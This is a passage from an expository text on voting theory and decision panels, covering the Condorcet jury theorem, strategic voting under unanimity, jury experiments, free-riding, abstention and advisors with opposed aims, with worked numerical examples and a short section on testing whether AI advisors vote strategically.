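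In some circumstances, adding a vote to an already unanimous panel can make its verdict less likely to be right. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show this with a police line-up. They take the accuracy of witnesses from experiments. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. But a line-up can be biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, their model gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

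| Unanimous witnesses | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| 10 | > 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.585 |
| 20 | > 0.999 | 0.540 | 0.500 |

If one line-up in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses all identify the suspect, and it never reaches 95 percent. If one in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Ten witnesses will all pick a guilty suspect from a fair line-up only 0.14 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a biased line-up. Ten identifications in a row raise the probability of bias from 1 percent to about 83 percent, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

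When a trial may be biased, a dissenting vote can strengthen the case for guilt, because it is evidence that the process was fair. Under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues model this court with error rates estimated for modern juries and assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95 percent of the time. If one trial in 100 is biased, their figures imply a probability of guilt of 0.59 after a unanimous vote, 0.79 after a vote of 22 to 1 and 0.99 after 20 to 3. They conclude that where such failures are possible, a decision rule may need a maximum level of agreement as well as a minimum.

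These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Gunn and colleagues treat bias as all or nothing, and they note that enough further votes restore confidence if a biased process can still tell guilt from innocence a little. Unanimity is less suspicious when good advisors would nearly always agree. If advisors approve 99 percent of good proposals and 1 percent of bad ones, and the same shared failure affects one case in 100, ten approvals out of ten still make a proposal 99.6 percent likely to be good. A designer should consider how often a properly working panel would be unanimous before distrusting a unanimous verdict.

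Li and Hai reach a similar result without a separate failure state. They show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval if errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In their example, nine advisors each approve 75 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones, and nine approvals can be weaker evidence than eight. This changes the best decision only if kappa lies between the likelihood ratios for nine and for eight approvals. The panel should then accept a proposal with eight approvals and reject one with nine, which no k-of-n rule can do. But the average correlations they measured on good and bad items were almost equal, so their data do not show that this problem is common in panels of language models.

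Repeating one test many times has the same limit. Gunn and colleagues consider a computer that checks whether a number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the error to at most 2^−128. But a stray memory error could make the program accept everything, and they estimate the chance of this over a month at 2.6 × 10^−13. After about 21 rounds, that chance exceeds the test's own error, so further rounds on the same machine add almost nothing.

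### Splits in sound panels

The opposite mistake is to distrust a panel because its members disagree. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if each side has at least two votes. For n independent advisors with accuracy p, where n is at least four and q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

1 − q^(n − 1) · (np + q) − p^(n − 1) · (nq + p).

The terms after the 1 are the probabilities that at most one advisor is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink as the panel grows, so large panels almost always split unless their members are perfect. With 20 advisors at an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet the panel splits in about 61 percent of cases.

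As a panel of n advisors grows, both a split and a correct majority become nearly certain, and the advisors' accuracy, p, determines which approaches certainty faster. The probability of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^n, and the probability of a wrong majority roughly like [4p(1 − p)]^(n/2). The two rates are equal when p = 4(1 − p), or p = 0.8. At an accuracy of 0.8 or above, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. At lower accuracies, a split eventually becomes more likely, first with six advisors at 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75.

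Adding advisors still makes the majority more accurate when each advisor's accuracy is below the 0.8 boundary, so the boundary is not a minimum standard for advisors. Splits and correct majorities usually occur together. With 14 advisors who are each right 70 percent of the time, the panel splits 95 percent of the time, its majority is right 94 percent of the time, and both happen 89 percent of the time. A designer also can't apply the boundary to a panel's average accuracy. When half the advisors are right 99.9 percent of the time and the other half 55 percent, the average is about 0.77, but Sasahara and colleagues found no panel size up to 400 at which a split was more likely than a correct majority.

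The formula is more useful for judging how much disagreement to expect. Sasahara and colleagues suggest telling users the margin, the estimated confidence, and how often a sound panel would split. They also suggest keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. They have not yet tested how people respond.

Too few splits can be a sign of shared errors, and a designer can count splits without knowing the correct answers. In simulations with the one-factor normal model, 14 advisors, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split on 82.5 percent of cases when the latent correlation was 0.2 and on 63 percent when it was 0.5. Independent advisors would split on 95 percent. Correlation also makes unanimous errors far more common. All 14 were wrong together on about one case in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5, compared with one in 20 million under independence.

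A shortage of splits has other possible causes. If advisors have an accuracy of 0.51 on half the cases and 0.89 on the other half, their average accuracy is still 0.7, but 14 advisors who vote independently on each case split only 73 percent of the time. The designer should therefore compare the panel with the formula within groups of cases of similar difficulty, which usually requires some known answers after all. A normal number of splits does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four advisors with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of about 0.37 that splits on 40 percent of cases, while four independent advisors with the same accuracy would split on 26 percent.

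## Why advisors with a shared goal may vote against their own judgment

An advisor who knows the approval threshold can sometimes help the panel by voting against their own evidence, so approval rates can change with the threshold even when no advisor is lazy or biased.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs of the theorem assume sincere voting without saying so. They modelled the panel as a game in which all voters want the better alternative and each has a private *signal*, which is evidence or an impression that the others can't see. They found that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a *Nash equilibrium* in this model, meaning that at least one voter could improve the expected result by changing only their own way of voting.

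A vote changes the result only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that the other votes leave the decision open. An advisor can't see the other votes, but can work out what they must be if their own vote is pivotal. Because the others vote on their own evidence, the advisor can infer something about the case from those votes. A rational advisor votes as if their vote were pivotal, even if that means voting against their own judgment, because in every other situation their vote makes no difference.

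### Three jurors under majority rule

In a simple example, three jurors decide by majority. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Each juror independently gets a guilty signal with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if the defendant is innocent. These signal rates come from *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023), which uses them for voters choosing a pandemic policy.

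A juror who sees a guilty signal and knows nothing else puts the probability of guilt at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. A juror who sees an innocent signal instead puts it at 0.14. Sincere jurors therefore vote as their signals indicate.

Now suppose two of the jurors do this and the third has a guilty signal. The third vote matters only if the other two split. A split has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the defendant is guilty and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the defendant is innocent, so it is evidence of innocence. Combining it with the guilty signal gives a probability of guilt of

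(0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.48) = 0.46.

The third juror should vote innocent despite the guilty signal, and sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

The calculation is easier to follow if we pool all three signals:

| Guilty signals among three jurors | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 0.919 |

Guilty signals are common even for innocent defendants, so two of them do not outweigh one innocent signal. But under majority rule, jurors who vote sincerely convict on two guilty signals. Their verdict is right with probability 0.972 when the defendant is guilty but only 0.648 when the defendant is innocent, for an average of 0.81. If one juror always votes innocent, the panel convicts only when both of the others have guilty signals, and its accuracy rises to 0.825. If the rule instead requires three guilty votes to convict, sincere voting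 has an accuracy of 0.8325, and no juror has a reason to depart from it. A juror with an innocent signal can then change the verdict only when the other two have guilty signals. In that case the probability of guilt is 0.46, so voting innocent is right.

Sincere voting can work fairly well even when it is far from an equilibrium. With 25 jurors who have these signals, majority rule with sincere voting is right with probability 0.923. Requiring 18 guilty votes to convict, which is the best threshold, raises accuracy to 0.998 and again makes sincere voting rational.

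### When voting one's signal is rational

A vote is *informative* if it always reveals the advisor's signal. When all advisors have equally good signals, informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule is the best one for informative votes. To see why, suppose the panel needs k approvals to accept a proposal and everyone else votes informatively. An advisor with a favourable signal is pivotal when there are exactly k favourable signals in total, so approving is right if k favourable signals justify acceptance. An advisor with an unfavourable signal is pivotal when there are exactly k − 1, so rejecting is right if k − 1 do not justify acceptance. Both conditions hold exactly when k is the best threshold.

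Condorcet's original setting, with even prior odds and equally costly errors, meets them under simple majority, so every member should vote their signal.

In other settings, a badly chosen threshold distorts votes in a predictable direction. Take the five advisors from the section on thresholds, who approve 80 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones, and suppose that kappa is 4, so the best rule requires four approvals. Under a simple majority, an advisor with a favourable signal is pivotal only if the other four split evenly. Three favourable signals and two unfavourable ones are only 2.33 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, which is less than 4, so the advisor should reject. Under a unanimity rule, an advisor with an unfavourable signal is pivotal only if the other four approve. Four favourable signals and one unfavourable one are 28 times as likely for a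 good proposal, so this advisor should approve. Requiring unanimity as a safeguard can therefore give an advisor who doubts a proposal a reason to approve it.

Sincere and informative voting can also differ because an advisor's belief depends on base rates as well as on the signal. Suppose 80 percent of software releases are safe, approving an unsafe release is as bad as rejecting a safe one, and nine reviewers each have a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A reviewer with an unfavourable signal should still think there is a 63 percent chance that the release is safe. If all nine vote sincerely, they approve every release, so the panel uses none of their evidence and is right 80 percent of the time. If they vote informatively, a simple majority is right 90.1 percent of the time. The best rule requires only four approvals out of nine. It is right 92.6 percent of the time, and informative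 voting is an equilibrium under it. To count the base rate once instead of nine times, the designer should ask reviewers what their own evidence indicates and account for the base rate when setting the threshold.

*Committee decisions* finds that informative voting remains an equilibrium under the best rule even if members weigh the two errors differently, as long as they are similar enough. In a panel of 12 with signals that are 80 percent accurate, seven guilty signals make guilt 94 percent probable and six leave it at 50 percent. If conviction takes seven votes, informative voting is an equilibrium when every juror's standard for conviction lies between those two figures.

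### Unanimous juries

Courts usually defend the unanimity rule as a protection for innocent defendants. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that strategic voting undermines this protection. In its model, a defendant goes free unless every juror votes guilty. Each juror receives a signal about the defendant's guilt, which is right with probability p whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Jurors want to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds the same threshold t.

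Let p be 0.8 and t be 0.9, with 12 jurors and even odds of guilt beforehand. If everyone votes informatively, a juror with an innocent signal is pivotal only when the other 11 have guilty signals. Guilty signals then outnumber innocent ones by ten, and each extra one multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, so the odds are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. The juror should therefore vote to convict despite the innocent signal, so informative voting is not an equilibrium.

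If jurors with innocent signals always voted guilty, however, the other votes would contain no information, and a juror with an innocent signal should go back to voting innocent. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and those with innocent signals do so with some probability σ. A juror then votes guilty with probability

v_G = p + (1 − p)σ if the defendant is guilty, and v_I = (1 − p) + pσ if the defendant is innocent.

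A juror will randomise only if both votes are equally good. For a juror with an innocent signal, the odds of guilt given 11 guilty votes must therefore equal the odds at the standard, which are 9 to 1:

[(1 − p)/p] · (v_G/v_I)^(n − 1) = t/(1 − t).

Write R for the ratio v_G/v_I. The equation gives

R = {[p/(1 − p)] · [t/(1 − t)]}^(1/(n − 1)) = 36^(1/11) = 1.385.

Substituting the expressions for v_G and v_I and solving for σ gives

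σ = [p − R(1 − p)] / [Rp − (1 − p)] = 0.576.

Jurors with innocent signals vote guilty about 58 percent of the time. The probability that a juror votes guilty is therefore 0.915 for a guilty defendant and 0.661 for an innocent one. Raising these to the twelfth power gives conviction probabilities of 0.345 for the guilty and 0.007 for the innocent, so the jury acquits about 65 percent of guilty defendants.

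For comparison, a rule that requires seven guilty votes out of 12 is the best one for these jurors, and they have no reason to vote against their signals under it. A standard of 0.9 means that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the losses use a kappa of 9:

| Rule and votes, 12 jurors | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
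| Unanimity, informative | 4 in a billion | 93.1% | 0.931 |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 0.69% | 65.5% | 0.717 |
| Seven votes, informative | 0.39% | 1.9% | 0.055 |

When jurors vote strategically, requiring seven votes to convict produces fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than requiring unanimity. If jurors instead vote according to their own signals, the unanimity rule very rarely convicts an innocent defendant, because it acquits nearly everyone.

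Enlarging the jury doesn't help under unanimity:

| Jury size | Innocent signals voted guilty | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.36% | 56.6% |
| 12 | 58% | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 101 | 94% | 0.83% | 69.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0.84% | 69.7% |

As the jury grows, each juror with an innocent signal relies more on the others, so each vote reveals less. This loss offsets the gain from having more votes, and the error rates approach fixed levels. If C is the product in braces above, here 36, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant tends to C^(−p/(2p − 1)), and the chance of convicting a guilty one tends to C^(−(1 − p)/(2p − 1)). Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that both errors tend to zero under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity. In small juries, unanimity can still protect the innocent better. With four jurors, the best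 rule requires three guilty votes. It convicts 2.7 percent of innocent defendants, compared with 0.36 percent under unanimity, but acquits far fewer of the guilty.

These limits assume that jurors can receive only two signals, each of fixed strength. If jurors' evidence varies in strength and a few may see nearly conclusive evidence of innocence, a large jury that must be unanimous to convict can do well, because when the defendant is innocent, at least one juror will probably have a strong reason to vote to acquit.

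The model also assumes that signals are independent given the state. When advisors share sources of error, they can infer less about the case from a pivotal vote than the formula implies. For the five advisors above, with a kappa of 4, a latent correlation of 0.5 makes unanimity the best threshold, so a lone doubter should reject instead of approving. An advisor who reasons about pivotal votes but overlooks shared errors will defer to colleagues too readily.

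### What a shared aim guarantees

Andrew McLennan gave a general reply in 1998. When all members have the same aim, the voting strategy that serves it best when everyone uses it is an equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the result by voting differently alone. If one member could, then all n members could switch to that other way of voting with the same tiny probability. Two would almost never switch at once, so the group would gain about n times as much as if only one member switched with that probability. The original strategy would then not be the best one for everyone to use, which contradicts how it was chosen.

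So if informative voting makes a large panel reliable, some equilibrium does at least as well. Condorcet's conclusion still holds, even though jurors may not vote as his proof assumes. In the three-juror example, the best common strategy under majority rule is to vote innocent on an innocent signal and guilty on 97.7 percent of guilty signals. Its accuracy is 0.8105, barely above the 0.81 of sincere voting. When the jury must be unanimous, the equilibrium is also better than informative voting by the jurors' own standard, with a loss of 0.717 instead of 0.931. But McLennan's argument compares strategies under a single voting rule, and changing the rule reduced that loss to 0.055.

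It also doesn't ensure that a panel will find its best equilibrium. Under unanimity, for example, it is an equilibrium for all jurors to vote innocent whatever they have seen, since no single juror can change the result. Han and colleagues deal with this by studying outcomes in which no individual or group of voters could gain more than a vanishing amount by changing their votes. As the electorate grows, every such outcome leads with near certainty to the decision that the majority would favour if it knew the true state.

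Informative voting has no such guarantee. Suppose voters get a high-risk signal with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.6 when it is low, the rates in another of Han and colleagues' examples. Both states are equally likely, and 101 voters with a shared aim decide by simple majority whether to accept a restriction that is right only if the risk is high. If they vote their signals, about 60 percent vote to accept even when the risk is low, so the majority almost always accepts and is right only 51 percent of the time. The best common strategy corrects for this lean in the signals by having voters with a high-risk signal vote to accept only about 72 percent of the time. The expected share of votes to accept then falls to 58 percent when the risk is high and 43 percent when it is low, and the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. A designer who knows the signal rates can do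 better, and more simply, by requiring about 70 percent approval and letting everyone vote informatively.

### Mistrials and straw polls

Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that a single vote for innocence acquits the defendant. But Povilonis (2026) notes that in 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split vote results in a hung jury. Oregon appears to be the only jurisdiction that permits acquittal without unanimity. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds the possibility of a mistrial to the model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium.

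The possibility of a mistrial gives each juror another way to be pivotal. Suppose the 12 jurors, whose signals are 80 percent accurate, vote informatively. If the other 11 vote guilty, a juror's vote decides between a conviction and a mistrial. If the other 11 vote innocent, it decides between an acquittal and a mistrial. In either case the 11 are almost certainly right. For a juror with an innocent signal, 11 innocent votes are four times as likely as 11 guilty ones. That juror should therefore vote innocent unless a mistrial does more than four times as much harm when the defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent. By the same reasoning, a juror with a guilty signal should vote guilty unless a mistrial does more than four times as much harm when the defendant is innocent as when the defendant is guilty.

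Coughlan argues that unanimous verdicts then perform better than those under any other rule. Wrong verdicts would be very rare, but if these jurors voted once without talking, they would all agree in only about 7 percent of trials, so most trials would end without a verdict. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how harmful mistrials are and on whether jurors can reach agreement by sharing what they know.

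His other change is to let jurors communicate before the final vote, for example in a nonbinding straw poll. With a common standard of 0.9, all 12 can report their signals honestly and then vote guilty together if at least seven signals indicate guilt. This produces the same verdicts as the seven-vote rule, even though conviction still requires a unanimous vote. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a false report would only make the group's decision worse. Jurors with somewhat different standards can do the same, as long as they agree on which verdict each possible poll result would justify.

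Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, generalise this point by allowing any form of communication before the vote, including private messages and several rounds of talk. They show that all threshold rules then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes, except the unanimity rules, where the threshold is one vote or all n. Suppose a group discusses a case, settles on an answer, and all its members vote for it. Under any of the other rules, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so the group can reach the same outcomes whichever of these rules it uses. Under unanimity, one member can still block the decision.

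Equivalence in this sense means only that the rules share a set of possible outcomes, some good and some bad. A group may still settle on different outcomes under different rules. In an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity doesn't appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

### Voters who do not calculate

Another reply is that real advisors may vote for what they believe. The incentive to do otherwise is often small, because a vote is rarely pivotal. In the three-juror example, one juror who stops voting sincerely raises the panel's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With 101 sincere jurors and the same signals, the gain is about 0.2 points, so even a mild preference for honest voting could outweigh it.

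Small changes in the model can also remove the incentive to vote strategically. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reverse Austen-Smith and Banks's finding for large electorates by adding voters who receive no information favouring either alternative. So a designer can't assume that advisors will vote strategically just because one model implies it. But the incentive under unanimity can be strong in small panels, where pivotal votes are common, and experiments have tested whether people respond to it.

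### Experiments with juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three or six people on a task structured like a jury's. Each group had to decide which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each member privately saw one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70 percent of the time. The experiment compared majority rule with unanimity, and voting directly with voting after a nonbinding straw vote.

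Without the straw vote, many people under unanimity voted to "convict" against their own signal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula, with both errors equally costly, gives the predicted rates:

| Group size under unanimity | Predicted share voting against an innocent signal | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | about 36% |
| 6 | 65% | about 48% |

So people did vote strategically, and more of them did so in the larger group, though the increase was smaller than the theory predicts. That shortfall has a large effect on the group's decision because a conviction requires all six votes. At the predicted rate of strategic voting, a group of six would wrongly convict about 19 percent of the time. At the observed rate of 48 percent, it would do so only about 7 percent of the time, assuming everyone with a guilty signal votes guilty.

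In the group decisions, however, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument suggests. This is evidence that unanimity can still protect innocent defendants when people are only partly strategic. The evidence is weaker for juries of 12, where the predicted distortion is larger and small departures from equilibrium compound over more votes.

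In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine vote by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and let some groups talk freely by computer first. They also varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. When groups voted without discussion, the rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. Discussion reduced these differences considerably and helped groups use their information better under every rule.

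In theory, if signals are 70 percent accurate and both errors matter equally, nine strategic members who cannot talk are right with probability 0.66 under unanimity and 0.90 under simple majority. If they share their signals honestly, they can reach 0.90 under either rule. Goeree and Yariv found that people mostly did share their signals, in messages open to the whole group, and that these messages predicted the group's choice well.

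The experiments make sharing unusually easy, because a person can report the colour of a ball in one word and everyone knows how strong that evidence is. A doctor's impression or a reviewer's unease is harder to convey. Conflicting preferences also change what some people say. In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, where members openly had different preferences, most participants told the truth and followed the majority of announced signals. A smaller, more sophisticated group consistently lied and voted by the rule that was best for them.

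### Testing AI advisors for strategic voting

Whether language models vote this way is an open question. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given models separate private signals, told them the voting rule, and compared their votes with these equilibria. Li and Hai's large study of model committees doesn't settle it, because they applied different thresholds only after collecting the votes, so the models couldn't respond to them.

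Before relying on a model's measured approval rates, a designer can test whether they depend on the voting rule. The designer gives the same model the same evidence on many cases, states the panel's size and what the other advisors know, and changes only the number of approvals required. If the model approves more doubtful proposals when told that the vote must be unanimous, its approval rates under one rule will not predict its behaviour under another. The designer could then ask each advisor for its own evidence or a probability, without mentioning the threshold, and apply the threshold separately. This is harder with human advisors because they usually know the rule, so it is safer to choose a rule under which their best strategy is to vote according to their own evidence.

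## Low effort, abstention and advisors with opposed aims

The calculations so far assume that each advisor has a fixed accuracy, votes, and wants the right answer. In practice, accuracy depends on effort, and each advisor has less reason to make an effort when the panel is larger.

### Free-riding on information

Suppose an advisor who investigates is right with probability p, and one who doesn't tosses a coin. Investigating changes the verdict only when the other n − 1 votes tie, and then it raises the panel's accuracy from one half to p. If all the others investigate, the gain is therefore

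(p − ½) · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2).

Suppose advisors who investigate are right with probability p = 0.7, and those who don't toss a coin. Investigating raises a lone advisor's chance of a correct verdict by 0.20. When all the other members of a panel investigate, one member's investigation raises the chance of a correct majority verdict by 0.084 on a panel of three, 0.053 on a panel of five and 0.027 on a panel of nine. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to each member and the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, everyone on a panel of three or five investigates. On a panel of nine, a member whose colleagues all investigate would rather toss a coin. The nine members together would gain 0.245 from that member's investigation, about five times the loss, but the investigator bears the whole loss and gets only a ninth of the benefit.

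Some of the nine will still investigate, because ties are more common when fewer colleagues are informed. If all nine behave alike, each investigates with probability 0.37, which makes the gain equal to the cost. The panel is then right with probability 0.678, compared with 0.837 for the panel of five and 0.7 for one advisor who investigates. With eleven members, investigating gains less than its cost of 0.05 even if all the others toss coins, so nobody investigates and the panel is no better than a coin toss. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016) finds more generally that small juries work better when inattentive jurors are as likely to be wrong as right and identical jurors behave alike.

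Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, used this kind of argument to answer American judges who had called juries of six inferior to juries of twelve. Condorcet's theorem supports those judges only if jurors learn as much on a large jury as on a small one. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, reworked his model with signals that are right 75 percent of the time, an attention cost of 0.1, and inattentive jurors who abstain. If a jury that has learned nothing is right half the time, their formulas give an accuracy of 0.75 for one juror, 0.71 for three and 0.69 for twelve.

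These figures apply when all jurors pay attention with the same probability. Bag and colleagues point out other equilibria, in which some jurors never pay attention and the rest behave like a smaller jury. Adding more inattentive jurors then doesn't change accuracy. A designer can encourage this outcome by naming the advisors who must investigate each case.

Greater accuracy can raise or lower the size of the largest panel on which every advisor investigates. If investigating has a cost of 0.05, that panel has one member at an accuracy of 0.6, five at 0.7 and three at 0.9. More accurate advisors have more to contribute, but their colleagues' votes tie less often, so each advisor's vote is less likely to decide the outcome. *Information Acquisition in Committees* likewise finds that the best committee size doesn't rise or fall steadily with the accuracy of members' information.

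### Voting rules and payments

The voting rule also affects effort. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that a rule close to unanimity can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough. If all five members of a panel must approve a proposal, and each recognises a good one with probability 0.6, a member's vote decides the outcome for only 13 percent of good proposals. At 0.9, the figure is 66 percent. Requiring unanimity from weak advisors therefore gives them little reason to become better informed.

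Payments can restore the incentive. To make all nine members in the earlier example investigate, a correct verdict would have to be worth 1.84 to each of them instead of 1. Rewarding each advisor's own vote is cheaper. Investigating makes that vote 20 percentage points more likely to be correct whatever the panel's size, so a bonus of 0.25 for a correct vote covers the 0.05 cost of investigating. To pay this bonus, the designer must find out the right answers later, at least for a sample of cases.

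*Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) considers members who don't care about the decision itself and whose reward depends on the committee's choice and the true state. For any committee size, the cheapest rewards that make members investigate also lead the committee to decide by majority. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) finds that even with well-designed payments, the best committee is small but always has more than one member.

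### How much an oversized panel loses

Free-riding doesn't always do much damage. In Koriyama and Szentes (2009), *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, committee members decide separately whether to pay for evidence, then pool any evidence they have and choose the answer it supports. There is a best committee size, and larger committees can do worse. But after subtracting the cost of the evidence, every committee above the best size, even in its worst equilibrium, does better than a committee with two members fewer than the best.

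In one of their examples, the decision affects 100 people and each piece of evidence alone would be right 84 percent of the time. Gathering evidence takes little effort, and the best committee size is 12. In a committee of ten, every member investigates, and the pooled decision is wrong in about 8 cases out of 10,000. A committee of 100 does even better on balance, despite free-riding. The loss from free-riding stays small because another piece of evidence is worth more when fewer colleagues investigate, which gives members more reason to gather it.

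The proof depends on two assumptions that a voting panel may not satisfy. The first is that members share their evidence, so those who haven't investigated add no noise, whereas the coin-tossers in the panel of nine do. The second is that the value of further evidence falls quickly and smoothly, which is plausible if some evidence is strong and some weak. Koriyama and Szentes prove that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no signals of equal strength. If one member already has such a signal, a second one can only match it or produce a tie, so it adds nothing. The others may then leave the work to one colleague, even if investigating takes no effort.

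A large committee's accuracy also depends on how much effort it takes members to learn anything at all. Martinelli proved in 2006 that if members can become slightly more accurate with almost no effort, each member of a large committee investigates only a little, but the committee's accuracy still approaches certainty. Koriyama and Szentes reply that gathering evidence usually takes a fixed amount of effort. A juror has to sit through the trial even to learn very little from it.

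### When a poorly informed advisor should abstain

An advisor who hasn't investigated can avoid adding noise by abstaining. If five members of the panel of nine investigate and the other four abstain, accuracy is 0.837 instead of 0.678. This arrangement is stable because each investigator raises the panel's accuracy by 0.053, which is enough to justify the effort, and a sixth would add nothing.

Even an advisor with an opinion may do better to abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) considers a choice between the status quo and an alternative. Uninformed voters believe there is a 0.9 probability that the status quo is better. At least one other voter knows which option is better, but nobody knows how many do. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, one of them can change the result only if informed voters have chosen the alternative, which means the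 alternative is better. If all the uninformed voters switch to the alternative, the same reasoning favours the status quo. Abstaining avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the informed voters.

The benefit of abstaining can depend on what other weak advisors do. In the earlier panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, accuracy rises from 0.792 to 0.9 if both weaker advisors abstain. But if only one abstains, the remaining two can tie, and accuracy falls to 0.75 if a coin toss settles ties. Neither weak advisor improves the panel's accuracy by abstaining alone, so a designer who wants them to defer must arrange for both to abstain.

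Partisans, who support one side whatever the truth, can give some uninformed voters a reason to vote rather than abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which 36 percent of voters always support one candidate, 28 percent always support the other, and 36 percent are independents who want the better one. Only a tenth of the independents know which candidate is better. In a large electorate, about a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which cancels the eight-point difference, and the rest abstain. The informed independents, who are under 4 percent of the electorate, then decide the result. If the uninformed independents all voted for the candidate they thought more likely to be better, that candidate would always win.

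The later paper *Aggregating Information by Voting* replaces the sharp division between informed and uninformed voters with expertise that varies continuously. Every citizen in its model has some evidence, yet many abstain because their better-informed peers are more likely to be right. So better-than-chance accuracy isn't a sufficient reason to require an advisor to vote.

Advisors may also abstain because voting takes effort, which can remove good votes as well as bad ones. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) assumes that people vote if their perceived chance of deciding the election is at least as large as the effort voting takes them. If that chance shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, even when a tie is expected, only people for whom voting takes no effort take part. The candidate with more supporters in that group then wins, whatever the majority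 prefers.

People may instead always see some chance of deciding a race that looks tied, however large the electorate. Meir and Ghalme show that turnout can then be substantial, but elections are nearly tied because a clear lead would keep people at home. In some of these elections the majority's preferred candidate still wins almost certainly, and in others only half the time. When advisors choose which cases to review, a designer should therefore find out whether they skip cases they know little about or cases that take too long.

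### Members who want the wrong answer

A member with an opposed aim does more damage than an absent or inattentive one. Suppose nine advisors vote by simple majority, and each honest one is independently right with probability 0.8. If two members always vote wrongly, at least five of the seven honest members must be right:

| Members who always vote wrongly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
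| Panel's accuracy | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.852 | 0.655 | 0.328 |

With two opponents, the panel still beats a single honest advisor. With three, it doesn't.

In a large panel, let s be the share of members who always vote wrongly. The share of correct votes settles near (1 − s)p, and the majority is reliable only if this exceeds one half. The condition is

s < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit on the share of opposed members is 0.17 when honest members have an accuracy of 0.6, 0.375 at 0.8 and 0.44 at 0.9. Above the limit, adding members in the same proportions makes the panel less accurate. If 40 of 101 members are opposed and the others have an accuracy of 0.8, the panel is right about 30 percent of the time. The same limit appeared earlier for followers who copy an opinion leader, because copying a leader who is wrong has the same effect as voting wrongly on purpose.

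If opponents always push in one direction, a designer can offset them by changing the threshold. Suppose two of the nine members approve everything. Under a simple majority, 14.8 percent of bad proposals get through. If the threshold is raised from five approvals to six, at least four of the seven honest members must approve. Only 3.3 percent of bad proposals then get through, while 96.7 percent of good ones are still accepted. This doesn't work against opponents who approve bad proposals and also reject good ones.

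### Opponents who know the other votes

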